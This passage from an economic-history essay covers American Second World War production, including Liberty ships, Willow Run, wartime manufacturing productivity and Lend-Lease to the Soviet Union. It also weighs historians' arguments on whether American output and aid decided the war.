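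Some of the speed also came from lower quality. Welders earned bonuses for fast work, and a few filled joints with loose metal and covered it with a thin weld. By 1946, 63 of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships had developed serious fractures, 19 of them bad enough to endanger the ship. Thompson estimates that as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, the chance of a fracture rose from almost nothing to nearly a third. Design changes in the spring of 1943 cut that risk to about a tenth. But the repairs and lost sailing time were equivalent to far less labour than the yard had saved, so poorer quality explains only a small part of the gain.

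In his 1997 paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson concluded that almost nothing was left for learning to explain. In the published version (2001), which has the same title, he is more cautious and says only that estimates of learning change when the new equipment figures are included. That caution seems right, because spending on equipment at Calship rose almost in step with the number of ships built, which makes their effects hard to separate with any statistical method. Landon-Lane and Rockoff still give most of the credit to long production runs, which let yards make standard templates for cutting parts. New equipment and a finished yard probably explain more than half of the fall in hours, and experience explains a smaller but real part.

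### Willow Run

The Ford Motor Company planned to build B-24 heavy bombers the way it built cars. It broke ground for a huge government-financed plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in April 1941, and promised a bomber an hour. The first one came off the line in the autumn of 1942, and the plant, which newspapers mocked as "Will It Run?", had delivered only 56 by the end of that year.

Ford had invested in hard steel dies, which press metal into shape and suit a product that stays the same for a year. The air force kept changing the B-24 as crews reported problems from combat, and each change could mean new dies. The plant was also some thirty miles from Detroit with little housing nearby, and workers left almost as fast as Ford could train them. In July 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman concluded that Ford had probably been wrong to copy a car assembly line.

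Willow Run eventually became productive after Ford moved some of the work to other plants and the air force agreed to accept standard aircraft and modify them afterwards at separate centres. In August 1944 the plant produced 428 bombers, close to one for every working hour. This was more than three years after construction started, and by then the Allies had landed in France and American aircraft production had passed its peak.

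### Did the war make industry more productive?

Stories like these encouraged the belief that the war had transformed American industry. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), calls it an economic miracle. He argues that manufacturers learned efficient methods under pressure and kept using them afterwards because people do not forget what they have learned.

Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, disagrees. He finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output for each unit of labour and capital combined, grew by about 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. It then fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, a total drop of about 9 per cent. Output per hour of work barely changed over those seven years, even though the capital that manufacturers used grew by nearly 7 per cent a year. Total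 factor productivity fell much faster during the war itself, by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944.

He gives several reasons. Firms had to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones. Shortages halted production lines, and managers hoarded materials in case they ran out. He compares the change to Ford's switch from the Model T to the Model A in 1927, when its car output fell from about 1.55 million to 400,000 in a year. Most of what workers learned about making bombers and Liberty ships was useless once the country stopped building them.

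The figures for the war years depend on how economists price weapons, which had no ordinary market. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. Bomber output was rising fast if a B-29 was worth three B-24s, but much more slowly if some of the extra cost was waste or inflation. Kuznets thought at the time that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable civilian industries had been in 1939. His preferred estimate of war output for 1943 was $48 billion, against $81 billion unadjusted. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 is better evidence than his figures for the war years, because factories were making mainly civilian goods in both years, which avoids most of the pricing problem.

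Ilzetzki's results for aircraft plants seem at first to contradict Field's. The government tended to give orders to plants that were already doing well, so a link between orders and productivity is weak evidence that orders raised productivity. Ilzetzki therefore used changes in other plants' orders for broad types of aircraft, such as fighters and bombers, which depended on military strategy. He found that a 1 per cent rise in demand raised a typical plant's productivity by about a third of 1 per cent. The gains were largest at plants already working near full capacity. These plants switched to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried harder to stop workers from missing shifts.

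Both findings can be true. A plant can get better each month at making a particular bomber, while industry as a whole loses efficiency because so many firms have just started on a new product. On this evidence, the United States produced its weapons mostly by putting far more people, machines and materials to work. Rockoff, who finds Field persuasive, attributes the conversion to hard work and a great deal of money.

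### How long it took

The table gives the main results. The munitions figures are from the War Production Board, as reprinted by Landon-Lane and Rockoff, and the other rows are rounded wartime government counts. Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All munitions, $ billion at 1943 costs | 2.8 | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
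| Military aircraft | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Tanks | 300 | 4,100 | 25,000 | 29,500 | 17,600 |
| Merchant ships, million deadweight tons | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 19.2 | 16.3 |

Factories fell far short of Roosevelt's 1942 and 1943 targets for aircraft and tanks, but shipyards beat the targets he had announced in January 1942. Tank production fell in 1944 because the army had decided it needed fewer.

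In May 1940, as German armies broke through in France, Roosevelt called for an industry able to build 50,000 aircraft a year. Kuznets and Nathan thought this was beyond the country's capacity. Factories reached that rate in the second half of 1942, a little over two years later, and by 1944 they were building almost twice as many. Aircraft also became bigger, so the numbers understate the growth in output. Tank production took about two years to build up after the first large orders. Total war production peaked in November 1943, three and a half years after the fall of France and almost two years after Pearl Harbor.

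Planners before the war expected mobilization to take eighteen months for a country that started from nothing on the day it declared war. The United States took about that long after Pearl Harbor, reaching 86 per cent of its peak munitions production in July 1943, but it had already spent a year and a half placing orders, building plants and drafting soldiers. Some of the work had begun even earlier with British money. Without that head start, comparable production would probably have come in 1944 or later. The weapons also had to be shipped across an ocean, and Field argues that the Allies could not have landed in Normandy in June 1944 without what American industry had produced in 1942 and 1943.

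## Did American aid save the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union received $10.7 billion of American Lend-Lease, about a quarter of the total, and Britain sent another £312 million of aid. Few historians doubt that these supplies helped the Red Army reach Berlin sooner than it could have alone. They disagree about whether it would have lost without them. The argument is mostly about 1942, when the Germans were still advancing, the Soviet economy was close to breaking down and only a small part of the aid had arrived.

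### The Soviet economy in 1942

Germany and its allies invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million men. By December they had reached the outskirts of Leningrad and Moscow, and by October 1942 they were at Stalingrad, on the Volga, about a thousand miles inside the country. The regions they occupied had produced 38 per cent of the country's grain and 84 per cent of its sugar, according to the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front*. The grain harvest fell from 95 million tons in 1940 to 29 million in 1942.

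Harrison's *Economic warfare and the battlefield on the Eastern front, 1941-1945* (2024) estimates what the country had left and how the government used it.

| Billion rubles at 1937 prices | GDP | Net imports, mostly aid | Total resources | Spent on defence | Spent on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 253.9 | 0.0 | 253.9 | 43.9 | 210.0 |
| 1941 | 218.7 | 0.3 | 219.0 | 61.8 | 157.2 |
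| 1942 | 166.7 | 7.8 | 174.5 | 101.4 | 73.1 |
| 1943 | 185.4 | 19.0 | 204.4 | 113.2 | 91.2 |
| 1944 | 220.3 | 22.9 | 243.2 | 117.2 | 126.0 |

Between 1940 and 1942 Soviet GDP fell by a third while defence spending more than doubled. Household consumption, civilian government and investment together shrank by two-thirds. Some of that fall reflects the loss of people to German occupation, because each year's figures cover only the territory the Soviet government still held. But those who remained were very poor. Factories ran down their stocks and did not replace worn-out machines. The government gave rations to about half the population, and only a privileged minority could live on them.

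Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, argues that the government mobilized too much, too fast. It moved so many workers and materials into the army and the arms factories that the output of steel and fuel fell as steeply as that of consumer goods, and the factories could not run for long without them. Unlike the Tsar's government in the First World War, Stalin's could take the peasants' grain and ration it. This kept the army and the war industries going, although millions of people starved.

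### The first aid was mostly British

Most of the Western weapons that the Red Army received in 1941 came from Britain. Lytton (2012), a thesis, says that British leaders decided within weeks of the invasion that the Soviets would probably hold out for a long time, and calls the first British shipments "substantial and relatively swift". The United States offered a $1 billion loan in October 1941 and replaced it with Lend-Lease a week later. Britain and the United States promised exact quantities of goods in agreements called protocols. Each protocol after the first covered one year. Robert Coakley's *The Persian Corridor as a Route for Aid to the USSR*, a US Army history, describes the two countries' shares of the first protocol as roughly equal. After June 1942 most of the goods were American.

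By the end of 1941 Britain had delivered 466 tanks to the Soviet Union. A HistoryNet article based on Soviet records opened after 1991 shows that the Red Army put them to use quickly. At the end of November the forces defending Moscow had only 670 tanks, of which 205 were medium or heavy. Researchers estimate that a few days later British tanks made up 30 to 40 per cent of the medium and heavy tanks there, and about ninety had seen action by 9 December. The National WWII Museum states that the Red Army held Moscow without Western help, but this is probably wrong, since the HistoryNet article names several battalions that fought in British tanks. The article still concludes that aid did not save the Soviet Union at Moscow. Ninety tanks were few compared with the 20,500 that the Red Army lost in the second half of 1941.

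British aid is hard to separate entirely from American aid. Britain made these tanks itself, but it received American tanks for its own forces that same year.

*The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* (Harrison 1993) compares British and American aid to the Soviet Union over time. By June 1943 Britain had sent £188 million, three-fifths of its wartime total. That was about $760 million at the official exchange rate, compared with some $2.5 billion of American shipments. Britain supplied nearly a quarter of the two countries' aid up to mid-1943, but only about a tenth over the whole war.

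### Three routes

By the middle of 1942 the Allies had found enough goods and ships to meet many of their promises, but they could not get the ships to the Soviet Union. Germany controlled the usual routes through the Baltic and the Mediterranean, which left three others.

| Route | Share of Lend-Lease tonnage, per cent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic and Arctic, to Murmansk and Archangel | 23 | German attacks, winter ice |
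| Persian Gulf, then overland through Iran | 24 | Poor ports and a weak railway |
| Pacific, to the Soviet Far East | 47 | Japan's control of nearby waters |

The Arctic route was the shortest. By the end of March 1942 the Allies had lost only one of the 110 ships that had sailed it. Hitler then moved ships and aircraft to Norway, and the long daylight of the northern spring made convoys easier to find. Britain, which provided the escorts, had to limit the number of convoys. Many of the 63 ships that left American ports for north Russia in April got no further than Iceland, and dockers in Britain eventually unloaded much of their cargo. Britain suspended the convoys in July and August. When it resumed them in September, the Germans sank about thirteen of forty cargo ships, and Churchill and Roosevelt cancelled the sailings for October and November. The Arctic route was therefore nearly closed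 while the Germans were fighting their way into Stalingrad.

The Persian Gulf route was much safer than the Arctic one, but in October 1941 the Iranian railway could carry only 6,000 tons of aid a month, less than one shipload. Soviet officials insisted on the Arctic route at first, apparently because they expected quicker deliveries and did not want British or American forces near their border. In September 1942 the Allies agreed that the US Army would run the ports and the railway, with a planned force of nearly 24,000 men. Deliveries through Iran rose from about 40,000 tons that month to 199,000 a year later. Coakley thinks that if the Allies had made this decision earlier, much more aid would have reached the Red Army during the battle of Stalingrad.

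The Pacific route carried the most aid. The Soviet Union and Japan were not at war until August 1945, so Soviet ships, unlike American ones, could sail past Japan. But the Americans did not risk sending obvious weapons that way, and the railway across Siberia could at first carry very little.

These obstacles delayed the aid more than any shortage of American factories did. Roosevelt made the Soviet Union the first priority for Lend-Lease in March 1942. A year later the Soviets had received 19 per cent of the total, against 46 per cent for the United Kingdom, according to the *Eighth Quarterly Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*. The Foreign Economic Administration's *Status of the Soviet Aid Program as of May 31, 1944* (1944) shows that 2.9 million of the 4.0 million tons planned for the year to June 1943 left port. In the following year shipments ran well ahead of the plan. Losses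 at sea also fell, from 14.2 per cent of the American cargo in 1942 to 1.2 per cent in 1943, according to Anastas Mikoyan's *Report from Mikoyan to Stalin and Molotov regarding Lend-Lease shipments* (1944).

American Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union was worth only $20 million in 1941 and about $1.4 billion in 1942. It rose to $2.4 billion in 1943 and $4.1 billion in 1944, then fell to $2.8 billion in 1945.

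### What the Soviet Union received

Harrison's lecture slides break down the American goods by value.

| American Lend-Lease goods, 1941–45 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Industrial products and materials | 3,078 |
| Food and other farm products | 1,686 |
| Aircraft and parts | 1,597 |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 1,411 |
| Guns and ammunition | 812 |
| Tanks and parts | 473 |
| Ships and boats | 241 |
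| Petroleum products | 80 |
| Total | 9,377 |

The goods included about 15,000 aircraft, 427,000 vehicles, 4.5 million tons of food, 2.8 million tons of steel, 2.7 million tons of petrochemicals, 15 million pairs of army boots and $1.1 billion of machinery. The petrochemicals cannot all be in the table's petroleum line, so some of the fuel is probably counted under industrial products.

Weapons and other military goods fell from half of American exports to the Soviet Union in 1942 to less than a third in 1944, when the Soviet Union was making nearly all the tanks and guns it needed. It continued to rely on the United States for goods that its own industry made badly or in small amounts. Soviet factories produced fewer than 200,000 motor vehicles during the war, less than half the number that came from America. In 1944 imports equalled 37 per cent of Soviet output for aviation fuel and 58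 per cent for animal fats, but only 8 per cent for rolled steel.

### The official figure of 4 per cent

For decades, Soviet writers dismissed the aid as "only 4 per cent". The figure came from Nikolai Voznesensky, who had directed wartime economic planning and published a book on the war economy at the end of 1947. He estimated that Allied deliveries of industrial goods equalled about 4 per cent of the output of Soviet state industry. Later writers often presented this as a share of everything the country produced over the whole war.

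Voznesensky's figure is misleading, though Harrison thinks it was probably not an outright lie. Voznesensky did not make clear whether it covered 1942 and 1943 or the whole war. If it covered only those two years, it left out the period when the most aid arrived. The economist Alexander Gerschenkron, who reviewed Voznesensky's book in 1948, pointed out that Soviet statistics made production look larger by counting some output twice. For example, when a factory turned steel into a tank, both entered the total. The official exchange rate made imports look smaller by valuing a dollar at 5.3 rubles, whereas Harrison estimates that a dollar's worth of American weapons was worth about 8.4 rubles at Soviet prewar costs.

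The government had been more open during the war. In May 1944 Mikoyan, who was responsible for foreign trade, sent Stalin a summary intended for the newspapers. It put American shipments up to the start of that month at $5.4 billion and 8.5 million tons.

By Harrison's 2024 figures, aid was about 10 per cent of Soviet GDP in both 1943 and 1944. In 1942 it was just under 5 per cent, close to Voznesensky's number, so the dispute about that year is mainly about how much difference 5 per cent could make.

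### How 5 per cent might have been enough

In 1942 the Soviet Union used resources worth 174.5 billion rubles but produced only 166.7 billion. The other 7.8 billion came from abroad, and Harrison describes it as mostly military goods with a small amount of civilian goods.

If the government had taken the whole loss out of defence, the resources for the war would have fallen by 7.7 per cent. If it had taken it all from civilian uses, these would have fallen by 10.7 per cent. A rich country could have absorbed either cut, but the Soviet Union had nothing to spare, because the army was already retreating and civilians were already dying of hunger.

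In his lecture slides, Harrison explains this with two minimums. If military spending falls below a certain level, the army loses, and if civilian spending falls below another level, the workers who supply the army starve. A country that can cover both minimums can shift resources freely between military and civilian use, but if it cannot cover both, it can avoid one disaster only by causing the other. Harrison believes that the Soviet Union was in this second position in 1942 and that aid was just enough to lift it out.

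The damage would also have grown with time. In a faster retreat, the Soviet Union would have lost more farms and factories, and their output with them. Hungrier workers would have produced less, and more of them would have died. Harrison concludes that without aid the Red Army might not have stopped the Germans on the Volga, and that Germany would most likely have won the war on the Eastern Front in 1943.

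He thinks aid was less critical in the later years. Soviet GDP alone in 1943 was larger than the country's total resources in 1942, including aid. He thinks that if aid had stopped then, the Soviet advance would have slowed and might have ended in stalemate.

### Is the calculation convincing?

Harrison's argument holds only if the minimum for survival was between 166.7 and 174.5 billion rubles, and the national accounts cannot show that it was. The Soviet Union survived on 174.5 billion, so the minimum was no higher than that, but it could have been well below 166.7 billion.

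Harrison's 1993 paper gives a reason to think that the Soviet Union could have done without aid in 1942 by cutting consumption further. He estimated that consumption per civilian worker fell by another 29 per cent between 1942 and 1943, and the country did not collapse. Cutting consumption to the 1943 level a year earlier could have freed more than the entire value of the 1942 aid. But his later figures show only a slight fall in household consumption in 1943, which leaves less room for such a cut. People may also have put up with more hunger in 1943 because their army was winning.

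More than a third of the American goods shipped to the Soviet Union in 1942 left port in the last three months of the year, and few of those can have reached the front before the Red Army's counteroffensive at Stalingrad began on 19 November. Half of that year's American exports to the Soviet Union were weapons, and in 1993 Harrison thought that Western weapons had added little to Soviet fighting power. British tanks coped poorly with the terrain and climate, and many Western aircraft were too complicated for hastily trained Soviet crews. Harrison's judgement is probably too harsh for the first winter, when better Soviet tanks were scarce. In July 1942 more than 16 per cent of the Red Army's 13,500 tanks were imports, most of them British.

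In 1993 Harrison put imports for 1942 at 16.1 billion rubles and thought that without aid the Soviets would have fought less well and "maybe only to a stalemate". He later halved the estimate but became more confident that aid had prevented defeat. He may have good reasons, since his picture of Soviet hunger in 1942 has become more detailed, but the change shows how much the conclusion depends on judgement. Aid in 1942 may well have been decisive, but nobody has shown that it was.

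### Later and at greater cost

Many military historians think the Soviet Union would have won without American aid. In *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945* (2001), David Glantz argues that the Red Army's winter counteroffensive at Moscow ensured that Germany could no longer win, and that after Stalingrad it was clear Germany would lose. Hardly any American aid had arrived by the time of the Moscow counteroffensive, and only about 15 per cent of the American total had left port by the end of 1942. In *When Titans Clashed* (1995), as reprinted on the website Weapons and Warfare, Glantz and Jonathan House estimate that Stalin "might have taken 12 to 18 months longer" to win without Western help, which would have put the end of the war in 1946. Charters Wynn, a historian at the University of Texas, also thinks, in his short essay *Lend-Lease*, that aid came too late to be decisive but saved many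 Soviet lives by speeding up the German retreat.

Glantz's case is strong for the period after Stalingrad but weaker for the months before. In the summer of 1942 the Germans advanced hundreds of miles and took more farmland, and it is easier to say they could no longer win now that we know the Soviet economy held. Glantz judges by armies and campaigns, Harrison by food, fuel and workers. An army can be strong enough to stop its enemy and still depend on an economy that is about to fail.

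Other historians have focused more on particular goods than on the total. Robert Huhn Jones, in his 1969 history of Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union, thought percentages hid the program's importance because the Americans supplied things the Soviets could not make. Trucks are the best example. When the Red Army broke through a German line, it had to carry food, fuel and shells forward from the nearest working railway. Horses were slow and ate much of what they hauled. With American trucks, field telephones and canned food, Soviet troops could keep advancing before the Germans formed a new line.

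Harrison accepts that these goods made the army faster and better coordinated, but not that it would have stopped without them. It would have relied more on horses, messengers and dried fish, and suffered for it. He also points out that the aid, whatever its form, did not all go to the war. For example, when American canned meat fed the soldiers, the government could leave more Soviet food for civilians and keep more workers on farms.

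To estimate how much of the aid went to the war, he compared 1943 and 1944 with 1942 and found that defence took about half of the extra resources, domestic and foreign. The same calculation with his 2024 figures gives only 28 per cent. If the government treated aid like any other resource, most of it after 1942 went to feeding people and repairing the economy.

The amount of aid mattered most in 1942, when the Soviet Union was short of everything, and the mix of goods mattered most from 1943 on. Few of the American trucks had arrived in time for the defence of Stalingrad. American exports of vehicles and parts to the Soviet Union were worth $114 million in 1942, less than exports of food.

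### What Stalin said

People who think aid was decisive often quote Stalin. On 30 November 1943, at Churchill's birthday dinner during the Allied conference at Tehran, he proposed a toast to American industry. *Boettiger Minutes*, by Roosevelt's son-in-law John Boettiger, gives his words in reported speech: "Without these planes from America the war would have been lost". In another American account, reproduced in *Tehran Conference (EUREKA)*, Stalin spoke of machines in general and mentioned Lend-Lease by name.

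The remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Stalin had just praised the United States, which he said would soon build 10,000 aircraft a month, and the Soviet Union received only about 15,000 in the entire war, or six weeks' output at that rate. He may have been thinking as much of the aircraft the Americans flew themselves, which, along with British bombers, were drawing German fighters away from the Eastern Front. He was also a guest at a party with allies whose help he still wanted. According to Wynn, Stalin told Roosevelt on another occasion only that victory would have been delayed without Lend-Lease.

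The aid took only about 4 per cent of combined American and British war spending between mid-1942 and mid-1945. More than 80 per cent of the German armed forces fought in the east in 1941 and 1942, and more than 60 per cent were still there in the summer of 1944. About 15 per cent of the Soviet population died as a result of the war, compared with 0.2 per cent of the American population. Truman later admitted that the United States had sent the aid partly to save American lives.

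## Did American production decide the Second World War?

American factories made far more for the war than the United States sent abroad under Lend-Lease. In 1944 they produced more combat munitions than Germany and the Soviet Union together, and about 60 per cent of the Allied total, according to Raymond Goldsmith's 1946 estimates, reprinted in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988). Historians agree that this output was enormous but disagree about whether the Allies would have won without it, partly because they are considering different victories.

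### Skill, then output

Harrison writes that economics ultimately "determined the outcome" of the war, but that until the end of 1941, or some way into 1942, military skill mattered more than wealth. German and Japanese forces used surprise, speed and better-led troops to defeat countries richer than their own. But they failed to win quickly, and from 1942 the war became one of attrition, in which the Allies could replace their losses, survive their mistakes and build up overwhelming numbers.

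| Great powers, GDP in $ billion at 1990 prices | 1938 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 1,629 | 1,798 | 1,862 | 2,064 | 2,325 |
| Axis | 686 | 911 | 903 | 895 | 748 |
| Allies for each unit of Axis | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The 1944 ratio was originally 3.3, before Harrison corrected an error in the Soviet figures. The Axis total includes occupied France from 1940.

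Harrison uses the 1942 coalitions for every year, so American output appears on the Allied side before America was at war. The countries Germany fought in the early years had a much smaller advantage, or none. In 1939 Britain and France produced about a fifth more than Germany and Austria. In 1941 Britain and the Soviet Union produced slightly less than Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France. The Allies had a two-to-one lead only because of the United States.

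German and Japanese conquests also narrowed the Allies' lead in potential output. If the territory each side held in 1942 had still produced what it did in 1938, the Allies and their colonies would have outproduced the Axis by only 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. But the conquered economies shrank. Germany took 30 to 40 per cent of the output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe that it had gone to war to get. France supplied Germany with as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union did.

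The balance of military manpower shifted just as sharply. In 1941 the Allied great powers had 12.1 million people in uniform and the Axis had 13.0 million. By 1944 the Allies had 28.6 million and the Axis had 14.8 million.

Harrison's figures for weapons cover 1942 to 1944, when the fighting was heaviest. The last column leaves out American production.

| Built 1942–44 | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Axis | Allies for each Axis weapon | Without the United States |
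|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 86,000 | 20,700 | 77,500 | 39,600 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Combat aircraft | 153,100 | 61,600 | 84,800 | 114,600 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Major warships | 6,755 | 651 | 55 | 1,359 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The warship row is the roughest, because it counts an aircraft carrier and a small escort as one ship each, and the German figure covers only submarines. Even so, the United States built less than half of the Allied tanks, about half of the aircraft and nine-tenths of the warships. Britain and the Soviet Union could have outbuilt the Axis in tanks without American production, but not in warships.

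### Leaving America out

Subtracting American output from the Allied total in the GDP table is a simple test of how much the Allied lead depended on the United States. In 1941 the Allies produced $1,798 billion, of which $1,094 billion was American. The remaining $704 billion was 0.77 times the Axis total of $911 billion. The same subtraction gives $627 billion against $903 billion in 1942, a ratio of 0.69, and $826 billion against $748 billion in 1944, a ratio of 1.10. On these figures, the Allies without America would have been well behind in 1941 and 1942, when the war could have gone either way, and slightly ahead by 1944.

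Goldsmith's munitions estimates tell against such a gloomy conclusion. They are in American prices of 1944 and leave out Italy.

| Combat munitions, $ billion | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Britain, Canada and Soviet Union | 15.5 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| Germany and Japan | 8 | 11.5 | 18 | 23 |
| All Allies for each unit of Axis | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
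| The same, without the United States | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union produced nearly twice as many munitions as Germany and Japan in 1942, although Britain and the Soviet Union had only about 70 per cent of the Axis GDP. They had turned more of their economies to making weapons, and sooner. But German and Japanese munitions output doubled between 1942 and 1944, while that of the three Allies rose by a third. By 1944 all of these countries were close to their limits, and without America the Allies produced only 1.2 times as many munitions as the Axis, close to the GDP ratio of 1.1.

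Neither calculation describes a world without American involvement, because the other countries' figures already reflect American actions. British and Soviet output depended partly on American aid, and Axis output fell in 1944 partly because of American bombing and American armies. Harrison's Allied total for 1944 also includes $117 billion from Italy, which changed sides after British and American troops invaded. Counting Italy with the Axis instead lowers the Allied-to-Axis ratio without America from 1.10 to 0.82.

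Other adjustments make the comparison more favorable to the Allies. The GDP table leaves out the British Dominions, mainly Canada and Australia, which produced about $115 billion in 1938. Adding them raises the 1942 ratio without America from 0.69 to 0.82. The table also counts all of Japan's output against Britain and the Soviet Union, though Japan and the Soviet Union were not yet at war. Leaving out Japan as well makes the two sides about level. But without an American fleet to fight, Japan would have been free to send far more ships, aircraft and troops against India and Australia, or to attack the Soviet Union from the east while Germany attacked from the west.

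The Allies would therefore have had something between a serious disadvantage and rough equality. Equality might have been enough to avoid defeat, but probably not to win. Harrison thinks that German and Japanese forces could have beaten their opponents throughout the war if numbers had been equal, and that the western Allies built up roughly a three-to-one advantage before they launched major offensives. The Red Army needed a smaller advantage.

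### Was wealth enough?

Richard Overy doubts that production totals explain the Allied victory. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995) he writes that in early 1942 "no rational man" would have predicted it. He argues that a large economy does not automatically produce an effective army, and that the Allies also needed commanders who learned from their defeats, leaders who cooperated despite very different aims, and people who believed the war was worth fighting.

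The contrast between Germany and the Soviet Union supports him. In 1942 Germany and the lands it controlled made more than three times as much steel as the Soviet Union, but the Soviets built about four times as many tanks and nearly twice as many combat aircraft. Germany did particularly badly in 1941, when the share of its national income going to the war rose from 40 to 52 per cent but, on Goldsmith's figures, its output of combat munitions did not rise. In *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), edited by Broadberry and Harrison, Overy reviews the possible reasons, which include interference by army officers in production, poor coordination, and the time German industry needed to learn to make new weapons.

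Broadberry and Harrison agree that organization and morale mattered, but they argue that both depended largely on resources. In the First World War, each defeat shocked the losing side into reorganizing its army and economy. These efforts usually succeeded as far as supplies allowed, but they could not fix a shortage of resources. Broadberry and Harrison add that in both wars armies of millions took terrible losses for years without collapsing. Since both sides could keep their soldiers fighting, the number of soldiers and the volume of supplies decided the outcome.

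In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison (2005) concedes part of Overy's case. He still thinks bad leadership or low morale was fatal only where resources were also short. But in the worst years of the war, Soviet resources were only about 70 per cent of Germany's, so wealth cannot explain why the Soviet economy kept going.

To explain it, he imagines citizens choosing between two kinds of behaviour. "Mice" do their duty and live on their rations, while "rats" steal either food to survive until victory or land and equipment that they hope the Germans will let them keep. He assumes that people choose whichever seems likely to leave them better off, not that mice are better people. If he is right, people's expectations about who would win affected how hard they worked, so Stalin's police and American food shipments could both have helped to hold the economy together.

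Broadberry and Harrison's argument also assumes that a country has time to correct its mistakes. France had a large, developed economy and seven million men under arms in 1940, counting those in its empire, but it surrendered after six weeks of fighting. Britain and the United States had that time because the sea separated them from the German army, and the Soviet Union had it because it had enough territory to retreat hundreds of miles.

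In *Chartbook Newsletter 25*, Adam Tooze thinks historians should ask why Germany took so long to lose. He describes its economy as surprisingly backward, with more people working on farms in the 1940s than serving in the armed forces, and its victory over France as a gamble that happened to succeed. He thinks Britain and Germany each produced about as many weapons as one would expect from their prewar industry, while the Soviet Union produced far more. So Soviet organization must explain much of the outcome, even in an account that stresses Germany's economic weakness.

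### Planes and ships

"There were no decisive battles in World War II," writes Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, in the introduction to *How the War Was Won* (2015). He judges the importance of each part of the war by the equipment it consumed, not by the number of soldiers who fought there. By this standard, the war in the air and at sea, where American production mattered most, was much larger than the war on land.

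In a 2015 review of the book, Harrison compared its figures with his own for the Soviet Union. In 1943 or 1944, air and naval equipment made up 83 per cent of munitions output in Japan, 74 per cent in the United States, 65 per cent in both Germany and Britain, and only 33 per cent in the Soviet Union. In July 1944, when German munitions output peaked, aircraft made up 48 per cent of it, and tanks and other armoured vehicles less than 8 per cent.

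O'Brien argues that the Allies destroyed much of this equipment before it reached a battlefield, and he describes three ways in which they did so:

1. They stopped factories from getting materials, mainly by attacking ships and railways. By the second half of 1944, Germany and Japan were producing far fewer weapons than they could have.
2. They bombed the factories themselves. This worked less well than the air forces had hoped, because bombing was not accurate enough until 1944. German aircraft output in the second half of 1943 was about 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.
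3. They caused losses between the factory and the front. Germany and Japan ran short of fuel and cut pilot training, so many new aircraft crashed or got lost on the way. By 1944 the Axis was losing a quarter of its aircraft "without firing a shot", as O'Brien puts it in the University of Glasgow's *New research reveals air and sea strategy behind victory in WWII* (2015).

By comparison, battles on land destroyed little equipment. At Kursk in July 1943, the largest tank battle of the war, German tank losses came to about 0.2 per cent of a year's munitions output. The figure is this low because it compares tanks with all the munitions Germany made, including aircraft. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2024), an anonymous reader's summary of O'Brien's book, gives German losses as about 350 armoured vehicles in the ten hardest days and 1,331 on the whole Eastern Front in about two months.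 Germany built more than 12,000 that year, so these losses were about 3 per cent and 11 per cent of annual production. German factories could still replace them, which is O'Brien's main point.

O'Brien also argues that bombing forced Germany to spend heavily on air defence and retaliatory weapons. Germany pulled fighters from the fronts to protect its cities, and by late 1944 only about 15 per cent of its aircraft were fighting in the east. He estimates that the V-2, a rocket that Germany fired mainly at London and Antwerp, cost as much as all the armoured vehicles the country built during the war.

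The argument is especially convincing for Japan, which had conquered lands rich in oil and bauxite but needed ships to bring these home. American submarines and aircraft sank the ships. John Alexander, reviewing O'Brien's *How the War Was Won* for the Royal Air Force's journal, reports that the Japanese navy lost 5,889 aircraft outside combat between November 1942 and June 1944, and only 2,754 in combat. O'Brien goes too far, however, in calling Japan at least the economic equal of the Soviet Union. The two made about the same amount of steel in 1943, but Japan's GDP that year was less than two-thirds of the Soviet figure.

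The case is less clear for Germany. German munitions output doubled between 1942 and 1944 despite the bombing, although it might have risen further without it. Harrison's chapter in the Broadberry and Harrison collection explains why economies under attack rarely collapse. It draws on the economist Mançur Olson, who studied the question as a young American air force officer and concluded that no single good is essential, because people can usually find another way to do what they need done. German industry, for example, kept going when the Allies bombed its ball-bearing factories.

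O'Brien's evidence also covers the combined British and American effort. Britain built almost as many combat aircraft as Germany in 1942–44, and would presumably have continued bombing without America. But it could hardly have kept up the same pressure on Germany while also guarding the Atlantic and fighting Japan.

### The Eastern Front

O'Brien accepts that most German soldiers died fighting the Red Army. In a 1999 study, the historian Rüdiger Overmans counted about 5.3 million German military deaths. About 2.7 million died on the Eastern Front by the end of 1944, and another 1.2 million died in the final battles in Germany in 1945, many of them fighting Soviet troops. Fewer than half a million died in western Europe and Italy before 1945.

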